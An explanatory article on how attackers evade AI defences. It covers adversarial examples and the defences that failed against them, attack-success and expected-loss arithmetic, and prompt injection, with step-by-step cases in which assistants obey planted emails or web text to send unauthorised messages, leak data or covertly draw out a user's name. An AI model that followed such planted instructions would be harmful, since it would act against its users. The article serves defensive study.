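# How attackers evade the security defences of AI systems, and what a breach costs

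## What an evasion attack is and how its success is measured

An evasion attack is an input that an attacker designs to get a wrong or forbidden result from an AI system already in use, without altering the system. The input may be a photograph with a few changed pixels, a spam message reworded to pass a mail filter, or a paragraph on a web page that an AI assistant will later read. Developers defend their systems with training, filters and limits on access, and attackers change their methods to get past each defence.

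OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test attack on the company's browser assistant, which can read a user's mail and act in the browser on the user's behalf. An automated attacker that OpenAI had built placed a hostile email in the user's inbox, with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asked the assistant to write an out-of-office reply. While working on that request, the assistant opened the hostile email, followed the instructions and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

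Such an assistant is built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters fitted to large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. This one is a language model, which receives text and produces text in response. The developer usually supplies a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before all other text. The user adds a request, and the software adds any emails or web pages the task requires. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can send a message or press a button. Without tools, the assistant could still have given a bad answer because of the email, but it could not have sent the letter.

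Many products also have filters, which are separate models or fixed rules that screen what goes into the main model or what comes out of it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a case in which a commercial product's filters failed. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and files, had a classifier to catch hostile instructions in incoming text, a filter to strip links from its answers, and a browser rule limiting which sites its pages could load content from. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found a way past all three with a single email. Once an employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, internal data could leave the company without a further click. The email passed the classifier because it read like a normal request to a human recipient. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that attackers had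 exploited it.

### Evasion, poisoning and model theft

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The stage distinguishes evasion from poisoning. An evasion attack happens after training and changes only the model's input, whereas in a poisoning attack the attacker corrupts the training data or tampers with the model's parameters during training.

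A spammer who rewords a message until the filter lets it through has evaded the filter. Vassilev and colleagues describe several large poisoning campaigns, around 2016, in which attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to shift what its spam filter learned, so that later messages would pass. This was possible only because Google kept updating the filter on newly received mail. A poisoned model stays faulty until somebody finds the damage and retrains or cleans it, but an evasive input doesn't change the model, which handles the next ordinary input as well as before.

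In model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, the attacker sends many queries to a model and uses the answers to work out its design or parameters, or to build a copy that behaves in much the same way. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards another attack, since an attacker with a good copy can use it to prepare evasion attacks in private.

Evasion can be simple. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passed 4,600 doubtful samples to human analysts. Among these samples, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

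NIST's use of "evasion" is narrower than the definition given at the start. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the word for attacks on predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, and list attacks on language models under separate names. The techniques differ, but in both cases the attacker controls an input while the model's parameters stay unchanged, and the same methods of measurement apply, so a single word for both is useful.

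### Whether the user is the attacker or the victim

Attacks on language models fall into two groups. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as giving instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and a third party writes text that the model takes for an instruction. The resignation letter and the Copilot flaw were both indirect prompt injections, meaning that the hostile text was in material the model read while working. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that jailbreaks mostly concern content that is dangerous to the public, while injections tend to harm particular people through stolen data, deleted files or unauthorised messages.

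The terms are not quite settled. NIST also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for attacks in which the user overrides the instructions of the application's developer. The user is again the attacker, and the attack is similar to a jailbreak.

The choice of defence depends partly on whether the attack is a jailbreak or an injection. Vassilev and colleagues list banning users, checking their identity and capping their queries among the responses to attacks by users. These measures can hinder a jailbreaker, who needs an account, but are much less effective against someone who uses injection. The attacker in the Copilot case had no access to the company's assistant and needed only to be able to email an employee. Asking the user to confirm a strange action is more useful against injection, because the user is the victim and will often refuse, whereas a jailbreaker will confirm.

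### What the attacker knows

Researchers grade attackers by what they can see of the model. Nasr and colleagues use three levels:

- With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's design and parameters, can watch its internal states, and can calculate how a small change in the input would alter the output (the basis of gradient attacks).
- With black-box access and scores, the attacker can only send inputs, but gets back the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. Small changes to the input then show whether the attack is getting closer, even while it still fails.
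- With black-box access to outputs only, the attacker sees the final label or text and nothing else.

Intermediate cases, called gray-box, are common. For instance, an attacker may know a model's design but not its parameters. Even with the lowest level of access, recent black-box methods can typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A developer can slow attackers by withholding scores and limiting the number of queries, but these restrictions also make the system less useful to honest users.

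Security testing nevertheless usually assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. This assumption is known as Kerckhoffs's principle, after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a cipher should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. The assumption is sensible because designs leak, staff change jobs, and patient outsiders can infer a lot from a system's responses. Nasr and colleagues make the same assumption and also grant the attacker ample computing power, so that a test measures the strength of the defence and not the limits of a particular attacker. The principle is rather demanding for AI, because a model has no obvious equivalent of a cipher's key, which its owner can keep secret and replace. If a defence depends on nobody knowing the wording of a filter's rules, restoring it after the wording leaks is harder than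 replacing a key.

Real attackers may well know less than the fully informed attacker used in a test. OpenAI makes a similar point about its automated attacker, which can read reasoning traces of the target model that the company does not disclose to outsiders. OpenAI expects this attacker to find weaknesses before others do. If real attackers do know less, such a test overstates what a typical outsider can do today, but it is still the better guide to whether a defence will last. The budget and knowledge of actual attackers also matter when estimating next year's losses.

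### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate can vary greatly depending on what is counted, so readers need to know which unit a figure uses. NIST reports on a public competition in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, so the success rate counted by model was 100%, but the share of individual attempts that worked was far smaller.

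Testers must also decide what counts as reaching the goal. Some count an attack as successful if the model prints a particular phrase. OpenAI trained its attacker towards a much harder standard, harmful tasks that unfold over tens or even hundreds of steps, and success rates measured by the two standards cannot be compared. Automatic scoring also makes errors, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. The attack success rate doesn't measure how much a defence reduces an assistant's usefulness, so it is zero for an assistant that refuses every request.

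The largest differences come from how the tester chooses the attacks. A static test runs a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. It takes little effort and is repeatable, but the attacks were listed because they worked against earlier systems, and the developer of a new defence may have trained it on them or on similar ones. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the attack against a particular defence, usually by trying a version, looking at the result and revising. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, so that the model keeps following it. Static attacks from a standard test succeeded against this defence as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search raised the success rate above 95%.

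A high success rate in a static test therefore shows that the defence fails against attacks anyone can look up, but a low rate is only weak evidence that the defence is secure. Adaptive tests have a milder form of the same weakness. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations may miss attacks that someone with more time, money or luck would find, so a success rate from an adaptive test is best read as a minimum.

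### Repeated attempts

A success rate per attempt can look reassuringly low, but an attacker rarely has to stop after one. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability *p* and that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − *p*. All of *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

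1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts and about an 87% chance in 100.

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

As the lower row shows, if a defence cuts the success rate tenfold, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. How much of an obstacle this is depends on how difficult or expensive each try is. Sending ten times as many emails costs a spammer almost nothing, but making ten times as many visits to a bank branch with a forged document would be much harder.

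Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. It overestimates when some targets are more vulnerable than others. If an attack always works on two tasks out of 100 and never on the other 98, its average success rate is 2%, but repeating it 100 times on every task still breaks only those two. The formula also overestimates if the defender notices the early failures and blocks the account or fixes the weakness. It underestimates when the attacker learns between attempts. OpenAI's automated attacker tests each candidate attack on a simulated copy of the target and uses the response to revise it before committing to an attack, so its later attempts are better than its first.

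NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which ran experiments on agent hijacking, advises testing attacks over multiple attempts because the results may be more realistic. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, which describes that work under the center's earlier name, reports that repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. With more than a handful of repeats, the rate would have risen further if every attempt on every task had had an independent 57% chance of success. Two attempts would have been enough to pass 80%, and six to pass 99%. The attacks probably succeeded at once on some tasks and failed repeatedly on others.

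### From success rate to expected loss

Success rates alone do not tell an organisation how much to worry. Vassilev and colleagues, following NIST's framework for managing AI risk, treat risk as a combination of how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. In its simplest arithmetical form:

expected loss = number of attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose a company's assistant faces 1,000 attacks a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs $500 to put right. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. The company then buys a better model, and the success rate falls to 0.2%. Encouraged by this, it lets the assistant make payments, and a successful attack now costs $50,000. With the same number of attacks, the expected loss rises to $100,000 a year, because the loss per success has grown a hundredfold while the success rate has fallen only tenfold. Attackers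 may well try more often too, since there is now more to steal.

Expected loss has to be calculated for each task and then summed, because some tasks are both easier to hijack and more damaging than others. Weights & Biases report that attempts to make an agent run a malicious script succeeded far more often than attempts to make it send a harmless email. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent faces 100 attacks of each kind. The email attacks succeed 10% of the time and each success costs $100, while the script attacks succeed 50% of the time and each success costs $10,000. The expected loss is then $501,000. Multiplying all 200 attacks by the average success rate (30%) and the average cost ($5,050) gives only $303,000.

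It also matters whether losses add up. Ten fraudulent payments cost about ten times as much as one, so the expected-loss formula works for them as it stands. But most of the harm from leaking a confidential file happens the first time, so a better estimate is the loss from one leak multiplied by the chance of at least one success, which the formula for repeated attempts gives. At a success rate of 2% and 100 independent tries, the expected loss is 87% of the file's value. Multiplying the file's value by the two expected successes would count the same loss twice.

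## Adversarial examples and the defences that failed against them

Since about 2013, researchers have attacked image classifiers, proposed defences and broken most of them. An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image and gives each possible label a score. The adversarial examples in this research usually differ too slightly from a correctly classified image for a person to notice. Most experiments use public collections of labelled images: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and larger photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet).

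### How a small change flips a classifier

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model favours a wrong label. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. For an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looks for the change δ that

maximises L(*x* + δ, *y*), with no element of δ larger than ε

The limit ε keeps the change small. Brightness in an ordinary digital image runs from 0 to 255, and a common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker move each value by at most 8 levels. Some tests instead limit the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared elements), so an attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels by leaving others alone.

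The simplest classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and chooses between two labels according to whether the total is positive or negative. Suppose that it has 1,000 inputs, that the average size of a weight is 0.5, and that the attacker may change each input by 0.01. To lower the score, the attacker reduces every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. All the small effects then point the same way, and the score shifts by

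1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5

If the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, a shift of 5 can take an image from 92% confidence in the right label to 8%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.5 and each change is equally likely to go up or down, the typical shift is about 0.16, or about one-thirtieth as large.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the shift in the score grows with the number of inputs, even though the largest change to any one input stays at ε. This assumes that the weights do not shrink as inputs are added. They tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. A person can see a change of that size but can still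 read the digit easily.

A year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had found adversarial examples for deep networks, which pass their input through several layers of calculation. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and found one for every image they tried on every network they studied. On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel cut accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network got 51% of them right. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

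Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear, not because they are so non-linear, as researchers had first suspected. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's main assumption. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and behave exactly linearly within each one. The straight path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many regions, and tended to cross more of them than a path in a random direction. The sum above therefore doesn't fully explain how a deep network fails, but it does explain why a thousand tiny changes can have a large effect when they are coordinated and almost none when they are random.

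### Attacks that follow the gradient

A deep network has no single list of weights for an attacker to read off. But an attacker with white-box access can calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall with a small change to each pixel. Developers use the same calculation to train the model. Goodfellow and colleagues turned it into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

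*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇L(*x*, *y*))

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image. The attacker keeps only the sign of each element, then moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Against one of the paper's stronger digit classifiers, this single step produced an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

The gradient describes the slope only at the starting image, so one long step can overshoot. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that the error rate on ImageNet under the one-step attack stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε rose sixteenfold, from 2 to 32.

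Projected gradient descent uses the room better by taking small steps and recalculating the gradient after each. In the form given by Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇L(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

The step size α is smaller than the limit ε. If a step moves a pixel past the limit, the projection Π returns it to the limit. If the limit is 8 brightness levels and each step is 2, a pixel can reach the limit in four steps, and the attack can use further steps to reverse pixels it first moved the wrong way.

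Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, had already combined gradient steps with a distance limit and a projection. They attacked a detector of malicious PDF files, which restrict an attacker in ways that images do not. The attacker can add content to a PDF but cannot safely remove any, because the file must still do its damage. The researchers also noticed that a detector's score is unreliable for files unlike its training data, so they added a term that made the altered file more like known legitimate ones. They aimed for files that the detector would confidently misclassify, because a defender could easily move the threshold to catch a file that only just passed. For attackers who could not see the detector, they proposed training a substitute on its answers and attacking the substitute.

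### Defences that hid the gradient

A gradient-based attack fails if the gradient is zero or misleading, even when a small change to the input would fool the model. Many of the defences published between 2016 and 2020 worked by disrupting the gradient in this way, though their designers seldom intended it.

Defensive distillation was an early defence against adversarial examples. The developer trains one network, then trains a second on the probabilities the first assigns to each label, using a modified softmax, the final layer that turns raw scores into probabilities. The method was supposed to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped an attack called the fast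 gradient sign method.

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the attacks had failed. Distillation made the raw scores much larger, which pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that small changes to the image had no measurable effect on them. With two classes, a lead of 5 in the raw score gives the losing class a probability of about 0.7%, while a lead of 500 gives it about one chance in 10²¹⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The attacker then can't tell from the probabilities which small changes would move the image towards the other label, although the boundary between the two labels may be as near as before.

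Carlini and Wagner made three minor changes to a standard attack, including shrinking the raw scores before the softmax. The modified attack made the network assign the attacker's chosen wrong label to 96.4% of digit images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. In August they published three new attacks that succeeded 100% of the time on networks with and without distillation. The older attacks had appeared to succeed only 0.5% of the time against distillation because they were flawed.

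Another group of defences tried to detect altered images and reject them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) notes that Carlini and Wagner got past ten such detectors in 2017. An attack aimed only at the classifier doesn't account for the detector, but an attacker who knows about the detector can include its score in the search for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. This makes the search harder, but there are usually many changes that fool the classifier to choose from.

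In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named the general fault "obfuscated gradients". Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count eight defences broken in that work. Gradients can go wrong in several ways, and each has a fairly simple remedy:

| What the defence adds | Effect on the gradient | How the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, or another step with sudden jumps | Zero almost everywhere, or undefined | Keeps the real step when running the model, but uses a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient |
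| Random changes to the image or model | Different on every run | Averages the gradient over many runs |
| A long internal calculation that cleans the image | Fades to nothing or becomes enormous | Calculates the gradient through a shorter route with nearly the same result |

Suppose a defence rounds each brightness value in an image to the nearest tenth, so 0.53 becomes 0.5. Raising 0.53 to 0.531 doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, but raising it to 0.56 changes the rounded value to 0.6, which can affect the model's answer. The attacker therefore calculates the gradient as if there were no rounding, uses it to adjust the image, and checks the result on the model with the rounding in place.

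After 2018, many designers tried to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen of these defences and broke them all. One was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the most active units in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image alters which units win, so the loss jumps about and its slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. An attacker can estimate the general slope by sampling many nearby points. The designers' own attacks were adaptive but too weak to find the changes that worked.

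Some defences failed against an attack that nobody had tuned to them. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain a public ranking of defended image classifiers, which they test with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some white-box and some black-box. They report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly when the attacker may change each one within the limit. The late-2020 edition of the ranking, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, includes four defences with ordinary accuracies of 89% to 94% on CIFAR-10 and robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. Another defence, k-winners-take-all, had an ordinary accuracy of 79.28% and a robust accuracy of 18.5%.

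Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. A designer's own robustness figure therefore deserves little weight until somebody else has tried to break the defence. The count does not show that every defence is worthless, because researchers prefer to attack defences that look breakable, and successful attacks are easier to publish than failed ones.

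### Training on attacks

Adversarial training has lasted much better. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an equal mixture of ordinary images and images altered by the one-step attack, recalculating the altered images as the model changed. Its error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates still at 86% to 90%, because random noise rarely resembles a coordinated attack. When the adversarially trained model was wrong, its confidence still averaged 81.4%.

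The weakness of this version is that it prepares the model for a single step. Madry and colleagues framed the problem as a contest between two optimisations:

choose parameters θ to minimise the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) over all permitted δ ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem, and the outer part is ordinary training. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a deep network, so training approximates the solution with projected gradient descent. For each batch of images, training runs several attack steps against the current model, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Ten attack steps require ten extra gradient calculations per adjustment, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

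The attacks used in adversarial training become harder as the model improves, and the defence doesn't depend on hiding anything. A white-box attacker can still calculate a useful gradient but finds fewer harmful changes within the limit. Later attacks have therefore lowered the published figures by only a few points. Croce and colleagues list an adversarially trained model from 2020 whose designers reported a robust accuracy of 58% on CIFAR-10, which AutoAttack reduced to 53.42%. Madry and colleagues' model still had a robust accuracy of 44.04% in the late-2020 ranking, well above many newer defences.

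The protection is narrow, however. A model trained against changes of up to 8 brightness levels may not withstand larger ones, or a printed patch that changes a few pixels completely. It can also do worse than an undefended model on natural disturbances. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog, an undefended model scored 74.4% and three adversarially trained models scored between 22% and 39%. Fog is an unfavourable case, and adversarial training helps on average across the full set of corruptions. Developers still need to test for the disturbances they expect, because robustness to one kind of change is poor evidence of robustness to another.

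### Guarantees from random noise

A good score after adversarial training means only that the attacks tried so far have failed. Certified defences prove that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Croce and colleagues generally exclude randomised defences from their ranking because randomness can hinder attacks without making the model more robust, but they make an exception for those with provable guarantees, citing 2019 work on randomised smoothing by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues.

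Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies all of them and returns the most common label. The guarantee follows from how the copies overlap. If an attacker shifts the original image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies around the new image largely coincides with the cloud around the old one, so the share of votes for each label cannot change much. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the winning label's share of the votes, with *p* above one half. The label then cannot change as long as the overall length of the attacker's change is less than

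σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, a 60% share guarantees the label against changes of length up to 0.13, a 90% share up to 0.64, and a 99% share up to 1.16. Since the defender can only estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee in practice carries a small, chosen chance of error.

These lengths are small. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 brightness values, and a change of length 0.64 spread evenly over them moves each by about 3 levels out of 255. Doubling the noise doubles the guaranteed length if the vote stays the same, but the vote seldom does, because noisier images are harder to classify. The ordinary network that Szegedy and colleagues tested got only 51% of digits right under strong noise. Developers reduce this loss of accuracy by training the network on noisy images, but the noise still removes detail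 that the classifier could have used. Certification also requires more computation for each answer, because the model must classify many copies of one image.

The guarantee covers only attacks that fit its mathematical definition. A certificate against small changes spread over an image, for example, does not cover a strong change to one corner. If the definition fits the threat, the certificate will still hold when someone invents a better attack, which no test can guarantee.

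### The best current scores and their cost

In a copy of the ranking dated 22 May 2026, Croce and colleagues put a 2024 model by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. The best model in late 2020 scored 65.87%, about eight points lower, and undefended models score 0% on the same tests. The 2024 model still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels.

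Except for defences with proofs, the ranking accepts only models that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These conditions exclude the designs most likely to fool AutoAttack, so a standard attack has an easier task than it would across all published defences.

Measuring how much ordinary accuracy a model loses in exchange for robustness requires a suitable undefended model for comparison. The leading CIFAR-10 model has an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%, about one point below the undefended model in the ranking. But that undefended model is an older, smaller network, and the best undefended models reach 99.5%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with several undefended references. The last column below uses only comparisons between models with the same architecture.

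| Test images | Largest change per value | Best robust accuracy (Croce and colleagues) | Ordinary accuracy of that model | Average loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training (Bunzel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 8.5 points |

The averages include many early models, and recent ones do better. On ImageNet, the mean ordinary accuracy of the robust models in Bunzel's comparison rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. Sources differ on the score of MeanSparse, a CIFAR-10 model. Bunzel gives 75.28%, which would put it first, whereas Croce and colleagues list it second with 73.10%, possibly because they replace a score when someone finds a stronger attack.

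Whether the loss of accuracy on ordinary images is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 8 points and raises accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 70%. If every error does equal harm, the defence reduces total harm only when attacks make up more than about 10% of all inputs. If an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one input in 900. Attacks are unlikely to reach either threshold on a service that sorts holiday photographs, but they might reach both on a filter for illegal images.

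### Language models that break defences

Adaptive attacks have always needed skilled people, who read the defence's paper, work through the code and find out why the standard attack fails. AutoAdvExBench tests whether language models can do this work unaided. The model receives a description of a defence and its code, and must write a program that produces adversarial images. To score the attack, the testers only have to measure the classifier's accuracy on those images.

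Carlini and colleagues began with more than 600,000 research papers and narrowed them to 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run even after several hours of work, often because it relied on outdated software. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 defences from a self-study course that implement ideas from the literature in clean, simple code.

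In the July version of their study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found that the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Among individual models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real defences, while the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%, so a test using only the tidy exercises would have missed most of the improvement between the two.

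Some of these defences had already been broken in published papers, which a model might have seen in training. This probably did not inflate the results much, because in the March 2025 tests success rates barely rose even when the researchers gave the model the relevant attack paper. The agents seem to have struggled mainly with applying a known idea to untidy code. Models have become considerably better at programming since July 2025, so 37% probably understates what current ones can do.

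## Prompt injection and the missing line between data and instructions

A prompt injection can be an ordinary sentence, and its author needs little knowledge of the target model. Fooling an image classifier, by contrast, usually requires calculating which pixels to change. Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream enforces the distinction between them.

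*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) reduces the problem to one line. A developer writes a prompt *p*, which might tell the model to inspect a bug report and fix the faults it describes. The software takes a bug report *d*, joins the two texts end to end (written ‖) and runs the model F on the result:

output = F(*p* ‖ *d*)

Anyone who can file a bug report can write *d* and include their own request in it. The model receives *p* and *d* as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments, and calculates which token is likely to come next. It applies the same calculation to sentences in *d* as to sentences in *p*.

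Most products mark the parts of a model's input, such as with a label for the user's turn or tags around a web page, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. This helps, but the model processes the markers as input along with everything else, so they make some outputs less likely without ruling any out. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Attackers can trick a model into following planted instructions even after its developer has trained it to respect the tags, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026).

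### From planted text to an action

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In one of their demonstrations, they gave a test assistant tools for reading mail, looking through an address book and sending messages. The attack went through five steps:

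1. The attacker sends the user an email that contains instructions for the assistant.
2. The assistant's software retrieves the email and adds its text to the model's input.
3. The model misreads the planted instructions as part of its task.
4. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to use. The surrounding software carries it out.
5. The assistant forwards the attacker's message to people in the address book, whose own assistants may process it in the same way.

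The fourth step passes ordinary security checks because the user's account has permission to send mail, the tool call is well formed, and the software usually can't trace the call to the sentence in the input that led to it. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because an outsider who lacks the necessary permissions gets the program to use its own.

The tools in that demonstration returned prepared content and could not reach real mail. But Greshake and colleagues also attacked a live product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser. They hid instructions in pages on their own computers so that the public would not come across them. Bing Chat ended a conversation if a user typed in a known jailbreak, but it accepted the same kind of text from a web page.

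In one session, the hidden text contained an instruction to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but no tactics for doing so. The chatbot answered a question about the weather, asked about the user's plans and job, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether they wrote under a pen name. An attacker may therefore need to supply only a goal. Injections into GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, were less reliable and worked much less well in larger programs. These demonstrations were qualitative, so they show that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work.

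An injection can also outlast the conversation it arrives in. In another staged test, the planted text made an assistant save part of the attack in long-term notes kept by the application, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. After the researchers reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation, which brought the instructions back into its input.

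### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Software developers have dealt with a similar-looking flaw before, in programs that use the language SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a web page asks for a customer's name, and the program behind it pastes the name into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, and may be able to copy or alter the whole database.

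The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with an empty slot, and the database treats whatever goes into the slot purely as a value. The database can store the visitor's text or compare it with other names, but it never runs it as a command. Because the database enforces this separation, the developer doesn't have to guess what attackers might type.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, though many experienced web developers assume they are the same kind of problem. The NCSC published his article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, on 8 December 2025. He gives the example of a recruiter's program that uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The model has no separate place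 for the CV, apart from its instructions, because it only ever predicts the next token. He concludes that prompt injection may well never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

A database can store a name without interpreting it, but an assistant has to process what an email means to summarise it, including any requests it contains. A good summary of a letter demanding payment has to mention the demand. The developer therefore can't simply keep outside text away from the calculations that respond to instructions.

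David C advises developers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and put firm limits on what the surrounding software lets it do. He warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording a request, and against products sold as a complete defence against prompt injection. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. He fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which became known in the 1990s. Those attacks peaked around 2010, and developers adopted safer defaults only after a decade of breaches.

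### Could a model have such a line?

Others argue that a different model design could supply the missing line. The best evidence comes from *ASIDE* (2025). A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "delete" starts with the same embedding whether it comes from the user's request or an attacker's email. ASIDE rotates the embedding of every token in the data by 90 degrees. If an embedding had only two numbers, this would turn (3, 1) into (−1, 3), which has the same length but points at right angles to the original. The model therefore gets a signal of whether each token is an instruction or data from the first layer onwards. If the software labels the text correctly, an attacker cannot forge that signal by typing a marker.

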